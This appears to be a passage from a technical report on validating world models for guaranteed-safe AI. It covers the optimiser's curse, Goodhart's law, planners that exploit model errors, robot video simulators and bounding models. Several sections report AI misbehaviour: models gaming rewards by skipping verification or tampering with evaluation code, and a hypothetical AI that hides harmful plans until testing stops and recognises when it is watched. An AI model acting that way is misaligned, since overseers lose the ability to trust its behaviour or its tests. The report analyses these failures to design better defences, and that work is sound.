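Rykiel (1996) found that writers on ecological models disagreed about validation. Some considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought it was only possible to show that a model is invalid.

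An influential reply is that a model only has to be good enough for a particular job, and doesn't have to be true. Parker develops this "adequacy-for-purpose" view in *Model Evaluation*. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses an example from climate science. Scientists gave some recent climate models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but continued to use them for some other quantities. Oberkampf and colleagues similarly write that engineers care about whether predictions are useful and accurate enough, not about the philosophical concept of truth.

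This reply seems right for most engineering. Taken strictly, the logical objection applies to a model of a bridge as much as to a model of the climate, yet people are right to trust well-designed bridges. The point about open systems is more useful if openness is treated as a matter of degree. A cable in a laboratory is almost closed and a national grid is very open, so results from testing the cable transfer more easily to new conditions than results from testing the grid.

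But the reply helps guaranteed-safe AI less, because the model's purpose there is so demanding. A grid model that is badly wrong for one hour in 100 may be adequate for planning maintenance. A proof about every order, though, needs a model whose range includes what really happens in almost every condition where the controller might act. If some of those conditions are untested, claiming that the model is adequate in them requires the same extrapolation beyond the data that worried Oreskes and colleagues.

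People also have to know the purpose before they can judge adequacy. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when some people generate data and others use it. Wallis discusses models of data, with an example from microbiology, but the builders of a world model could face the same difficulty if they can't foresee what the AI system will propose.

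The grid's engineers could at least limit the model to a purpose that their records support, and leave winter storms to human operators. The operators' experience would cover such storms no better than the model's data, but they could keep the lines well below their limits and watch what happened.

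## What changes when an optimiser or an adversary chooses the actions?

A world model that is right nearly every time can still be wrong about most of the plans an AI system carries out, because searching for the best-looking plan tends to find the model's mistakes. This can happen even in conditions that engineers have tested thoroughly. Average accuracy describes plans chosen without regard to the model's errors.

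### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose a grid's world model wrongly passes one plan in 10,000. The verifier proves such a plan safe, but it would overload a line. An AI controller examines 100,000 plans for the next hour and picks the cheapest one that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that it meets at least one wrongly passed plan is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

On average it will meet ten. Whether it picks one depends on how the model's errors relate to cost. Cheap plans often send a lot of power down the lines from the cheapest power stations. The verifier rejects plans that overload those lines, except where the model understates the load. A plan that passes because of this error may well be the cheapest one left.

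If the errors were unrelated to cost, the search would do little harm, because the cheapest plan would be no more likely to be wrong than any other plan that passed. That risk would be about one in 10,000 if nearly all plans passed, and one in 1,000 if only a tenth did. The search is also harmless if the error is small everywhere. For example, if the model never understates a load by more than 15 megawatts and the proof requires a margin of 20, the controller can safely examine any number of plans. But a low average error rate doesn't show that errors are unrelated to cost or that they are small everywhere.

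### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the model's estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

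The effect grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. For 100,000 options it is about 4.4. If a grid model's load estimates have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and the controller picks the order with the lowest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 15 megawatts too low with ten orders and 44 too low with 100,000. The proof in the original grid example had a margin of 20 megawatts, which is enough to cover the first error but not the second.

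Errors that all the options share don't have this effect. If every estimate relies on the same weather forecast, a mistake in the forecast raises or lowers them all together and favours none of them. It can still cause a blackout, but searching harder doesn't make that more likely. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. This removes the curse if the prior expectations are right, but Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from.

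The optimiser's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the law applies to safety specifications, and it applies to world models for the same reason. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. In a grid they might look like this:

- Regressional: the controller picks plans whose loads the model happens to underestimate, as in the optimiser's curse.
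- Extremal: the best-looking plans take the grid into conditions where the model's patterns no longer hold, such as a winter storm.
- Causal: in the records, lines rarely overload while a certain generator is running, but only because operators run it on quiet days. The controller starts the generator to prevent an overload, and it has no effect.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the model's inputs so that a harmful plan passes.

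*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much damage selection does depends on how common very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a plan's score as its true value plus an error. If both are normally distributed and the true values vary more than the errors, picking ever higher scores keeps improving the true value. If the errors are also independent of the true values and have half their variance, about two-thirds of a very high score is true value. This is fine for someone who just wants a good plan, but less reassuring when the score is a safety margin, because the true margin is about a third smaller than the score.

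If large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a very good plan. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors also tend to occur with poor plans, so selecting more strongly for high scores drives the true value to its minimum. Engineers would struggle to tell which case they are in, because a few thousand comparisons provide hardly any information about one-in-a-million errors.

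*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If an AI system can vary the probabilities of its actions even slightly in every direction, any model that gives different scores to at least two policies is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality. Restricting the system to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

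The contradiction may be tiny, though, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. No reversal larger than ε can occur on both sides if the planning horizon is shorter than

√(ε/δ) steps.

If δ is one in 10,000, a designer who can tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward can plan about 100 steps ahead. A designer who can tolerate only a hundredth of that loss can plan about 10 steps ahead. δ has to hold for every state and action, like the ε in the earlier bound on accumulated errors.

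### Agents that exploited their models

The best-known early demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 plays, all with random moves, of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network on the recordings to imitate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that were not possible in the real game. It could move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some plays, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move in a way that made the fireball vanish.

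They could make the imitation more or less random with a setting called temperature. The scores are the average number of time steps the controller survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers that did almost perfectly in the model did slightly worse than chance in the real game. Adding randomness to the model made its errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary search set them by keeping whatever scored well, so exploiting a model doesn't require understanding it.

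Recent planners have the same problem with much better models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied publicly released world models that predict what a robot or a simulated agent will see next. In one task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, generates similar ones and repeats. Its plans worked in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted better and better results. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

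Tian and colleagues traced the errors to the training data, in which the recorded positions changed only half as fast as the images showed. The model's error on its validation data was normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. Some planners were less fragile. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

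Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, found a similar pattern when they trained a language model to shop. After 120 rounds of training in a store simulated by another language model, the agent bought exactly the right item in 51.5% of test tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in the actual store software. Between rounds 30 and 75, purchases that the simulation wrongly counted as successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts, while successes wrongly counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12. Part of the rise may have come from the agent completing more purchases, but selection for reward would also produce this lopsided pattern.

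### Who or what is choosing?

The controllers and planners in these experiments picked whatever scored best, without seeking or avoiding the model's errors. An optimiser like this should be tested on its own final choices, made with the same objective and amount of search as in deployment. If a long run of such plans succeeds, engineers can claim a low failure rate for that optimiser in those conditions. The claim doesn't extend to a longer search, as the planner's fall from 56% to 28% illustrates.

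An outside attacker who knows the model poses a different problem. For example, a criminal who has stolen a copy of the grid's world model and controls 100,000 internet-connected car chargers could search the model for a situation in which it would understate the load, then switch on chargers to create that situation. A sample of ordinary conditions can't represent the attacker's choices, because the attacker can cause situations that rarely occur naturally. The engineers need a team that looks for such situations with at least as much access, computing power and time as the attackers they want to withstand. If the team finds nothing, the engineers can report how much it searched ("six months of searching found no error") but can't claim a failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an adversary might be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

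The hardest case is an AI system that has inferred where the model is wrong. It may have helped write the model or know more about grids than the engineers do. It doesn't need to examine 100,000 plans, because it can propose one that wrongly passes at the first attempt. It may also recognise when it is being tested. If it holds back harmful plans until the checks stop, its proposals during testing aren't evidence of what it will propose later. The test cases therefore have to come from people and other AI systems that search for model errors without relying on its cooperation. Checking a random sample of real orders would also help, as long as the system can't predict which orders will be checked and a bad order does limited damage.

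Such a system needn't be malicious. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. In 72% of those cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, which suggests that models often treat shortcuts as legitimate solutions. Simple changes to the environment removed 88% of the exploits. But models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so good behaviour on easy problems is weak evidence of good behaviour on hard ones.

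Results from indifferent optimisers may not carry over to these systems either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how optimising a learned score eventually lowers real quality, and warned that the patterns it found may not hold once AI systems can deliberately manipulate the score.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

One common remedy is to make the planner pessimistic where data are sparse, so that it treats unfamiliar plans as risky. This helps when the search leaves the validation domain, but not when the data are plentiful and wrong, as in the two-room task. The model in that task predicted that nearly all the failed plans would end in familiar scenes, so measures of novelty distinguished failed plans from successful ones little better than chance. Tian and colleagues also penalised plans on which five versions of the model disagreed. This raised success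 from 39% to 61%, but the versions could still share mistakes.

Adding a check on the plan's consistency worked better. A small separate network estimates which actions would have produced the predicted scenes, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions. Success rose to 76% after 30 rounds but fell to 65% after 60. Once a check is part of the score, the optimiser also searches for plans that get past the check.

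Limiting the search reduces exposure to errors. A controller that examines 1,000 plans instead of 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of encountering one that was wrongly passed. But if it searches every minute, about 137 searches a day will still include one. Stopping early also misses good plans, and in the two-room task, success never exceeded 56% with early stopping. A limit on the number of submitted plans also does not restrict an AI system that can search before it submits anything.

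Testers can search adversarially for plans that the model wrongly passes and then correct the model, but the search has to be extremely thorough. Suppose they eliminate 90% of the errors, so that the model wrongly passes one plan in 100,000. A controller that examines 100,000 plans still has a 63% chance of finding at least one wrongly passed plan. If the testers eliminate 99% of the errors, the chance is 9.5%. A computer can generate millions of suspicious plans, but the testers can confirm an error only by comparing the model with the real grid or with a simulator they trust more.

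The remaining option is to retest the model repeatedly against the optimiser's own proposals. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *WoVR* (2026) with a model that generates video of a robot arm at work. They trained the model on 1,500 recorded attempts, trained the robot's policy inside it, and then refined the model with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. The robot's average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. A rival method that used the same number of recordings but never updated its model reached 50.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retesting, because Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model and kept the simulated runs shorter.

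Retesting can take fewer checks if engineers choose the right cases. When Mao and colleagues could check only a quarter of the shopping agent's groups of attempts, they picked those where a correction would probably change the training most. The agent reached 61.0%, compared with 53.5% when the checks were random. But each correction gives the optimiser a new model with new errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a learned scoring system slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with every round. Retesting also means carrying out the proposals, which nobody should do when the proposal is a microbe that might spread.

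### What a maturity profile would need to record

The PCMM's top validation score, 3, depends on how relevant the test conditions are to the application, not on how the test actions were chosen. A grid model could therefore score 3 after tests on human operators' orders alone, even if an optimiser will choose from millions of possible orders when the model is used.

A profile for guaranteed-safe AI would therefore need a separate element for adversarial validation, meaning tests on cases that somebody chose in order to make the model fail. It would have to record at least the following:

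- who or what chose the cases, and how much they knew about the model
- how many plans the search examined, compared with the number the AI system will examine in use
- whether the testers compared the results with the real system or only with another simulator
- how many wrongly passed plans each round of testing found, including the round after the last correction
- which versions of the AI system and the world model the testers used

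Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale for verifiers that could also be used to grade the search. At level 4, an automated tool generates inputs and adapts them to the system's responses. At level 5, it also uses the system's internal states. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the search has left uncovered after a finite time, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The scale is designed for checking an AI system relative to its world model. To apply levels 8 and 9 to the world model itself, engineers would need to bound its error in cases they haven't compared with reality, and they can't get that bound by searching further inside the model.

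A score for adversarial validation would also expire sooner than the others. If the grid's operators upgrade the controller to search ten times as many plans, they need to repeat the tests, even if the grid and its world model haven't changed.

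## How well do current learned world models predict, and how would they be rated?

The best learned world models of 2026 rank robot controllers in nearly the same order as real trials do, but they still mispredict many simple physical events. One of the best-documented models would score close to 0 on every PCMM element except validation.

A learned world model is a neural network that developers train on recordings instead of writing equations by hand. Many recent ones take an image of a scene and a planned series of movements, and generate video of what should happen next. Developers use them to test robot policies because trials on real robots are slow and need constant supervision. People can also carry out the same movements with a real robot, and comparing the results with the video gives unusually direct evidence of how well the models predict.

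### Testing robots in generated video

Google DeepMind's robotics team describes one such simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team trained Veo 2, a general video generator, further on robot recordings until it could predict the views from four cameras around a two-armed robot. The team then ran eight versions of a policy in the simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting a brown bar into a lunch bag. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

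The team also edited the scenes digitally and rebuilt them on a real table. It changed the background, added soft toys as distractions, or replaced the object the robot had to pick up. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that a new object would reduce success the most and the toys the least, and the real trials broadly agreed. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Altogether, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

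Later systems have reached higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 between its simulated results for eight policies and a leaderboard of real-world tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for a model given the first image and the recorded actions from 90 sessions with each of six policies.

These results are impressive if the goal is to pick the best policy, but predictions can correlate highly with real success rates and still be far off. If three policies succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and a model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too low.

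A model can also predict the success rate accurately but be wrong about individual trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 trials and the model predicts 60 successes. The model could still be wrong about 80 trials, if it predicts success in all 40 that failed and failure in 40 of the 60 that succeeded. A verifier has to approve particular actions, so it needs the model to be right about each one.

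The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating success may lead evaluators to reject good policies, while overestimating it may lead them to approve bad ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies did slightly better in the simulator than in reality, even though the tests began from the same kinds of starting positions as the training data. *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a conventional simulator rather than real robots as its reference, found a similar bias in a baseline model that often showed a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. For a policy that succeeded 10% of the time in the reference simulator, the line fitted to the baseline's results gave about 18%, compared with about 9% for *DreamTrue*'s own model. That model also reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

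The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement depends on which policies the developers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may give a wrong estimate of how well a policy performs if that policy reaches new situations or exploits the simulator's errors.

### Longer videos and simple physics

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several video models with real recordings over 40 seconds. Each model had to continue from its own earlier output, so its mistakes accumulated. The worst model's squared image error grew roughly fivefold between the first eight seconds and the last eight. Giving another model a memory of the first frame and of earlier scenes cut its final error by more than half.

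Ma and colleagues also checked which automatic measures of video quality correlate with correct predictions of whether a robot will succeed. Some were badly misleading. Background stability, for example, correlated at −0.45 with human scores for the models' predictions, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

*World-in-World* (2025) tested models in four environments where an agent used their predictions to decide what to do. Visual quality didn't guarantee that the agent succeeded, and how well the video followed the agent's actions mattered more. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking videos but did less well on measures specific to robots.

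In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight video models follow physical laws. They gave each model the first frame of each of 40 simple experiments and a description of what should happen. They then tracked the objects in 1,280 generated videos and compared the measurements with the laws. For example, a dropped ball should fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100 overall.

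Scores varied widely between experiments. All eight models scored above 93 when water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. For the falling ball, they averaged 26.61, although every video passed a check that the objects stayed visible and continuous. That check contributed at least 12 points, so the average score for the physics itself was at most about 17 out of 100. All eight models scored zero for the physics in an experiment where a floating piece of ice with a stone inside melts. The water level should drop, because the sunken stone displaces less water than it did when the ice held it up.

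Small differences between these scores mean little, because when Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos, their automatic scores agreed with a human's ranking in only 52% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 57%. The low scores are less likely to be measurement errors, since the same software gave an average of 97.5 to computer-drawn videos that obeyed the laws.

World models have particular trouble with contact in robot tasks. *WorldPhy* (2026) collected more than 12,000 human scores for videos from 13 models on 300 robot tasks. It found that the models were persistently weak at showing how contact makes objects move and how objects support each other, both of which affect whether a robot drops a glass.

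Collisions pose a similar problem for world models of driving. Developers of driving models such as GAIA-3 list policy evaluation among their uses, but *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) tested existing models on crashes and found physical failures. Its measures include whether the cars' total momentum stays the same and whether they lose a plausible amount of energy. A driving policy's safety depends heavily on collisions, but ordinary driving records contain few of them.

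### Accurate orbits without gravity

A model can predict extremely well without having learned the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns, then trained a 109-million-parameter neural network to predict each next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

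Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics. Their reasoning was that a learner reveals its assumptions when it has to generalise from a few examples. They gave the network a small number of correct values for the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had represented orbits in terms of masses and distances should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor.

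They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three left out distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

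In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of Othello, a board game, and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such a network keeps enough information to predict the next move but loses much of the rest.

A world model is dangerous in conditions where the information it lacks starts to matter. The simulation in the orbit experiment left out the planets' attraction to each other because it was small. Someone who knew Newton's law of gravitation could add this attraction and work out what happens when two planets pass close together, but a network with only a collection of rules for ordinary orbits has no basis for doing so.

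Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could learn to predict a different quantity, so their experiment doesn't prove that its predicted orbits would be wrong in new conditions. The network might be adequate for a specification that concerned only the positions of planets in ordinary solar systems. The five strange formulas are only the best fits to poor predictions, and may not describe what the network computes.

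The result also does not apply to every neural network. Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment by Lemos and colleagues (2023) that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. Lemos's network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, so it had to find only the formula for the force.

### Forecasting what people will do

The grid's world model also has to predict people, since they decide when to switch on their heaters. Forecasting contests give some evidence of how well AI systems can predict social and economic events. In a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals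 had led by about 20 points.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, written by the forecasters who run that benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.) The individual results on Metaculus are a little less favourable to AI, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Matching professional forecasters is a remarkable achievement, but it doesn't limit how wrong a single forecast can be. Forecasting contests often use a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Consider two forecasters who each answer 100 questions. One gives a probability of 91% to the correct answer every time. The other gives 95% to the correct answer on 99 questions and only 1.3% on the last. Their average scores are the same:

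ln 0.91 ≈ (99 × ln 0.95 + ln 0.013)/100 ≈ −0.094.

If the last question was whether a storm would overload the grid, the second forecaster would have been almost certain that it wouldn't.

An average of −0.094 over 100 questions means that nobody can have given the correct answer a probability below about 0.008% on any of them. This limit is far too weak to be useful, and it doesn't apply to the next question.

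Good forecasters are sometimes badly wrong. Professional forecasters gave a 6% chance that China's youth unemployment rate would exceed 18.0% in August 2024, and the official figure was 18.8%. Metaculus lists this among the questions on which bots and professionals did very differently.

A verifier also needs the world model to predict what people would do if the AI system took a particular action. This is harder than answering most contest questions, and contest organisers can't score predictions about actions that nobody took.

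### An illustrative profile

Google DeepMind's simulator is a good candidate for a trial PCMM assessment because the team described both its tests and the simulator's failures. This report's author assigned the scores below based on the published paper, and they are not an official assessment. They apply only to using the simulator to rank robot policies on short tabletop tasks.

| Element | Published evidence | Score |
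|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Numerical positions for the robot, but only images of the objects | 0.5 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | A network trained entirely on data | 0 |
| Code verification | None reported | 0 |
| Solution verification | None reported | 0 |
| Model validation | Over 1,600 real trials, mostly about one outcome | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Tests of how scene changes affect success, but no analysis of the simulator's uncertainty | 0.5 |

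The validation score is the most debatable. The real trials closely matched the intended use and some covered altered scenes, which is more than level 1 requires. But the team mainly compared success rates and didn't separately test processes such as friction or grip. Level 2 also requires a good account of the uncertainty in most of the measurements. Another assessor might reasonably give a 1 or a 2, but not a 3, because the PCMM limits validation to 2 when either verification score is 0.

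The verification scores are zero because of a lack of published evidence. Google DeepMind may well have tested its software thoroughly, and an assessor inside the company could give higher scores.

The profile would change if a verifier used the same simulator to approve a robot's movements near people. The team did look for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved as predicted.

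These successes show that the simulator can find real dangers. A guarantee would depend on its predictions that a movement is safe. To measure how often it misses a danger, the team would have to test in reality many scenes that the simulator had passed. The paper describes no such test. It does describe objects appearing from nowhere in the simulation while the robot handles something else, and difficulty simulating small objects and contact. A validation score of 1 seems generous enough for approving movements near people, since success at packing a lunch bag isn't directly relevant to injuries.

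### Is level 0 a fair score for learned physics?

As a fully empirical model, the simulator gets 0 for physics fidelity, the same score as a straight line through five measurements.

Part of the problem is that Oberkampf and colleagues had differential equations in mind. Engineers can check that the error of a simulation that solves such equations shrinks as its steps get smaller, but a video model has no equations that its output is supposed to solve. Oberkampf and colleagues recognised that other kinds of model, such as those of electrical circuits, need a different idea of representation. Adapting the verification elements to neural networks would be in the same spirit.

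For code verification, developers could train the same type of network on data generated by a known law and check whether it recovers the law, as Vafa and colleagues did with planetary orbits. This would test the training method, not the finished world model. For solution verification, they could repeat a prediction with different random seeds and more computation, and measure how much the result changes.

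The score for physics is easier to defend, because the orbit network and the falling balls both support the PCMM designers' warning against extrapolating from fully empirical models. The strongest counterevidence is the simulator's success with edited scenes, but the toys and objects in those scenes were new to the robot's policies, not necessarily to the simulator. Veo 2 was trained on a huge collection of videos, which probably included many teacups and teddy bears.

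A score of 0 is a fair warning about untested conditions, but it would be unfair to use it to judge the model's predictions in tested conditions, where the validation evidence is a better guide.

Developers can raise the physics score by building known laws into the model. On the PCMM, a model partly based on physics and partly calibrated to data can score 1. One driving system, OmniDreams, generates camera images with a neural network and uses a conventional simulator for traffic and physics. The grid's engineers could similarly use a learned model only to forecast demand, although the forecast on its own would still score 0.

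## Is a model that only bounds outcomes easier to validate?

A bounding model is easier to refute than a predictive model, but no amount of data can prove it right. Its builders try to include every outcome that could occur, rather than find the most likely one as they would for a predictive model. Nobody can reliably forecast how much electricity millions of people will use in a storm, so engineers may only be able to defend an upper limit.

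### A car that has to stop

Take a car that brakes in a straight line. Once the brakes are fully on, it stops after a distance of

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road. On a dry road μ is about 0.7, so from 20 m/s (72 km/h) a predictive model gives a stopping distance of about 29 metres.

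A bounding model might allow any friction coefficient of 0.3 or more, to cover rain and worn tyres. The car then stops within 68 metres. If the specification is that the car must not hit a barrier 70 metres ahead, the verifier can prove that the car meets it without anyone knowing the friction that day.

The figure of 68 metres is 39 metres too long as a prediction for a dry road, but it is correct as an upper bound. It also holds on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, where the car needs 51 metres to stop. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 204 metres, so it would hit the barrier at about 58 km/h even though the proof contained no mistake.

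The grid's world model was also a bounding model. It assumed that swings on the line would not exceed 80 megawatts, and the storm invalidated it in the same way.

### How to write a bound down

The friction model gives a range without probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, where a model lists what could happen next but not how likely each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour in the same way, with a list of things people might do.

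Often the builders know something about the probabilities but not the exact numbers. They can then use a set of probability distributions, as the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows. For example, a road authority might put the chance of ice tonight between 0 and 3%. ARIA's programme aims to support such models. Ammann wants its tools to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which people express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability.

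A Markov decision process describes a series of steps in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In the interval version, each probability is a range. Suppose that after a dry kilometre of road, the next one is dry with a probability of 90% to 99%, wet with 1% to 8%, and icy with 0% to 3%. The specification forbids driving on ice, and the verifier has already calculated that the chance of reaching ice over the rest of the trip is at most 10% from a dry kilometre and 20% from a wet one.

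To find the worst case now, the verifier gives ice its highest probability, 3%. It then gives a wet road as much as it can, which is 7%, because a dry road must keep at least 90% and the total has to be 100%. The result is

0.03 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 13.4%.

The verifier works backwards this way from the end of the trip, for every state and action. This gives an upper limit on the risk that holds for any probabilities within the ranges.

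A sound abstraction, which Level 4 on the ladder of world models requires, leaves out detail without leaving out any outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues define it with five ingredients. X is the set of real states, with every detail of the car and the road, and f describes how the real state changes in one step. A is a simpler set of states, and g describes how those change. A relation a connects the two by giving the simple states that describe each real state. The condition is

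f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "do the left one first" and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows for everything on the left. In words, if the real system takes a step and someone then simplifies the result, the model must be able to reach that result by starting from the simplified state. (The full definition also covers systems that change at random.)

For example, the simple state could be the car's speed in metres per second, rounded down to a whole number, with each step being one second of braking. On a dry road, a real car at 20.4 m/s slows to 13.5, which rounds down to 13. Starting from 20, a model that allows any friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1 returns every whole number from 10 to 18, including 13. On ice, the real car would slow only to 19.4 m/s. That rounds down to 19, which isn't in the model's set, so the abstraction isn't sound for icy roads.

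### Why a proof about a sound bound holds in reality

If the bound is sound, the real car's speed after each second, until the car stops, lies within the set that the model returns. So the model's outcomes include every real outcome. If the verifier has proved that none of the model's outcomes breaks the specification, no real outcome can break it.

When the model uses probabilities, its set of distributions includes the true one, so the real risk can't be higher than the highest risk under any distribution in the set.

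A sound bound would also solve the problem of an AI system that searches for the model's mistakes. Even if a controller examined 100,000 plans, the verifier wouldn't wrongly pass any of them.

The argument only works for claims that something will never happen. The friction model allows a car to stop in 29 metres, but this doesn't prove that any real car will.

The kind of bound also has to suit the claim. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three relations between a model and a real system:

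- Reachset conformance: at every moment, the model's range contains every value the system can produce. This is enough to prove that the load on a line never exceeds 1,000 megawatts.
- Trace conformance: the model can reproduce every complete sequence of values. A proof that the load never stays above 950 megawatts for more than five minutes needs this.
- Simulation conformance: the model also reproduces the internal states behind those values, such as the temperature inside the cable.

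To see why sequences matter, imagine a model in which the load alternates every minute between 900 and 970 megawatts and may start at either, so both values are possible in any given minute. If the real load stays at 970 for an hour, it never leaves the model's range. But in the model the load never stays at 970 for two minutes in a row, so the verifier would prove that this can't happen, which is false of the real grid.

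In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, models built for reachset conformance contained 99% of new runs at each point in time, but could reproduce none of them as complete sequences. The strictest conformance relation can make a model less precise. For a simulated drone, it widened the model's ranges by about 67% in each dimension.

### One observation can refute a bound

A prediction that a car will stop in exactly 29 metres is nearly always slightly wrong, so one miss means little when engineers validate a predictive model. A single stop of 75 metres, however, refutes the claim that the car always stops within 68 metres. Even 1,000 stops of 29 metres would not prove that claim, because the next stop could still take 204 metres.

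Bounding only the outcomes makes some of the validation work easier. Since the stopping distance always increases as friction falls, testers can look for the most slippery road the car will ever meet and test it there, instead of measuring the distance at every friction from 0.3 to 1. They don't need very precise instruments either, unless a result comes close to the bound. Testing only at the extreme doesn't work for quantities that rise and then fall, such as the output of wind turbines that shut down in strong winds, because the worst case may be somewhere in the middle of the range.

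Bounds on probabilities are harder to refute. If a model says that at most 3% of kilometres are icy, one icy kilometre is no evidence against it. Ten icy kilometres out of 100 would be strong evidence against it, because if the bound were true and the kilometres were independent, this would happen less than once in 1,000 trials.

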